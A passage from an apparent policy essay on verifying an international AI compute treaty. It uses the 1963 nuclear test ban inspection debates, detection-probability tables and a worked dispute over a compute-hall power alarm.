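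A similar exception in an AI treaty could exempt the halls that other states most want to inspect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed forces, objected to a comparable exception proposed for sensitive Soviet bases in a nuclear test ban. They said that refusing access to a sizable area on security grounds would be "tantamount to a veto", but they would accept very small exclusions if inspectors could still get close enough to tell whether there had been a test. An AI treaty could apply the same standard by letting a state close a control room but not a room full of AI chips.

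### Three inspections or seven

The test ban negotiators also had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union was offering three.

American officials did not even agree on how many suspicious events there would be. The Joint Chiefs cited an estimate of about 150 a year in the Soviet Union. William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 and thought intelligence might eliminate half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among a year's suspicious events, and that inspectors chose events at random and recognised every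 test they inspected. Their chance of catching at least one would have been:

| Suspicious events in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections | Twenty inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 percent | 22 percent | 52 percent |
| 25 | 50 percent | 84 percent | Nearly 100 percent |

The number of suspicious events mattered more than the difference between three inspections and seven. Real inspectors would have done worse, because they would have had to search a large area for signs of an explosion deep underground. The Joint Chiefs calculated that, because the proposed search areas were so small, more than half of all inspections of real tests would have missed the explosion site.

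Better seismographs could have improved these estimates, but officials would still have had to decide how large a chance of detection was enough. Foster thought six inspections a year would be acceptable, while the Joint Chiefs had never approved fewer than 12 to 20. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet offer came partly from a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator, speaking without an interpreter present, had proposed two to four inspections, but he insisted he had said eight to ten.

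One American proposal tried to give both governments the number of inspections they wanted. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner noted that 73 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting three inspections a year for the whole country and adding two just for the Kuriles. The allowances would run for five years, so the United States could use up to seven inspections in a single year. An AI treaty could similarly set a larger inspection quota for halls with few secrets than for military sites.

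In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The treaty that the two countries signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections, and the two countries chose to leave those tests unlimited rather than agree on how much doubt about compliance to accept.

### How much certainty is enough

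Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find this harder the more dangerous a technology seems. But a government that demands certainty may get no agreement, and so learn less about its rival than it would have from imperfect inspections.

Foster accepted some doubt because he thought that, although the Soviet Union might get away with one or a few secret tests, inspectors would probably discover a series large enough to matter. The Joint Chiefs replied that small tests below the limit of detection could still produce important advances. They disagreed about how much cheating it would take to change the military balance, as well as how much inspectors would catch.

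A single breach might be enough in AI, because a state needs to train a powerful model only once and can then copy it. Daley acknowledges that a large lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case the leading state would have little reason to join even a system of mutual warning. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a state stands to gain from successful cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be. If the secret weapon in the example gave its owner all 100 instead of 90, inspectors would need a 56 percent chance of detecting each attempt, up from 44 percent.

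The danger of a missed breach depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A training run just above the MIRI draft's main ceiling would use much less compute than DeepSeek-V3's, so with 2025 methods it would be unlikely to give a state a decisive lead. Inspectors could tolerate some doubt about runs of that size if they were very likely to catch one 100 times larger. Better algorithms would gradually remove this margin. The margin also offers little help with a ban on agents, because an agent could do serious damage in a single cyber operation.

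A treaty could therefore specify the chance of detection it requires for breaches of different sizes. For example, inspectors might need a 50 percent chance of catching a run at the ceiling within a year, but a 95 percent chance of catching one ten times larger within a week. Negotiators would still choose these numbers politically, but they would have to state openly how much doubt they accepted.

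### Rules for settling a dispute

Even a good system will produce results that nobody can immediately explain. A hash check can fail because someone changed a record or because a drive corrupted a single bit. Daley recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. States would also need a procedure for deciding whether a breach had occurred.

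As soon as an alarm sounded, the two sides could seal the relevant sensor readings and records to preserve the evidence, and the state would switch off the disputed chips. The state would then have a day to explain what had happened. If the explanation was not enough, the inspectors would repeat the test before asking for wider access.

| Problem | Repeat test | Wider access | Result if the state does nothing more |
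|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | Run the declared work again under the same sensor | Re-execute a sample of records in the audit room | Count the chips' full capacity during the alarm as training |
| Failed hash | Check a second copy of the record | Examine the records and power readings around it | Treat the record as missing |
| Refused entry | Offer another way to show compliance | Admit one inspector, or someone from a neutral country | Report a breach of the duty to give access |

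Disputes need default outcomes because otherwise a guilty state could delay. A refusal should count as a breach of the access rules, but not as proof of forbidden training. Iraq shows how dangerous it can be to confuse the two. An accuser might also abuse these rules to make a rival choose between revealing a secret and accepting a finding against it, so each side should have a limited number of access requests.

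If wider access did not settle the dispute, it would go to a joint commission of technical experts and diplomats from both sides, meeting in private. New START had such a commission. A commission split equally between two rivals can easily deadlock, so the treaty would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days after the alarm. By then the commission would have to issue an agreed finding or publish both opinions with the evidence each side allowed it to release. Each government would decide for itself how to respond.

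### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose the power monitors at the reference site raise an alarm for 1,000 chips, in five pods of 200, from one until ten in the morning. This is too many chips for the usual random false alarms. At the hall's normal training speed, they could have performed

1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 32,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

in those nine hours. That is above the MIRI draft's reporting threshold but only about an eighth of its ceiling for post-training. The state switches off the five pods and says that it had updated a translation model, which changed the chips' power use.

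Two days later, staff run the updated model on harmless documents while the inspectors watch the alarm. Four pods produce the same pattern as before, but the fifth does not. The state says the fifth pod had been translating much longer messages, and it will not run them again in front of foreigners. This explanation could be true, so the inspectors ask to use the audit room.

The state should have 16,200 records of the disputed work, each covering one pod for ten seconds. But 240 of them, covering 40 minutes on the fifth pod, do not match their hashes. The state blames a faulty drive and has no second copy. The audit room re-executes 300 of the other records, chosen at random, and every result matches. Each check takes half an hour, including erasing the memory, so all 300 take a little over six days.

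If more than 1 percent of the remaining records had hidden forbidden training, checks in the room would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding some of it, assuming that re-execution works as intended. One percent of those records represents about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Forbidden training during the missing 40 minutes could have used another 1.9 × 10^20, for a total of about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 3 percent of the reporting threshold.

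The commission meets in the third week. Some of its members suspect that the state damaged the records deliberately, but nobody can prove it. On day 26 the commission finds that there was no reportable training run and that the state broke its duty to keep records. It adds 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to the hall's running total of unexplained computation and requires the state to keep two copies of every record. The state may then switch the pods back on.

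Under a ban on agents, the commission would have had much more trouble reaching a finding. In the missing 40 minutes, the fifth pod's 25 servers could have issued about 3,700 commands at the pace of the imaginary attack on a foreign port, and the inspectors would have had no record of them.
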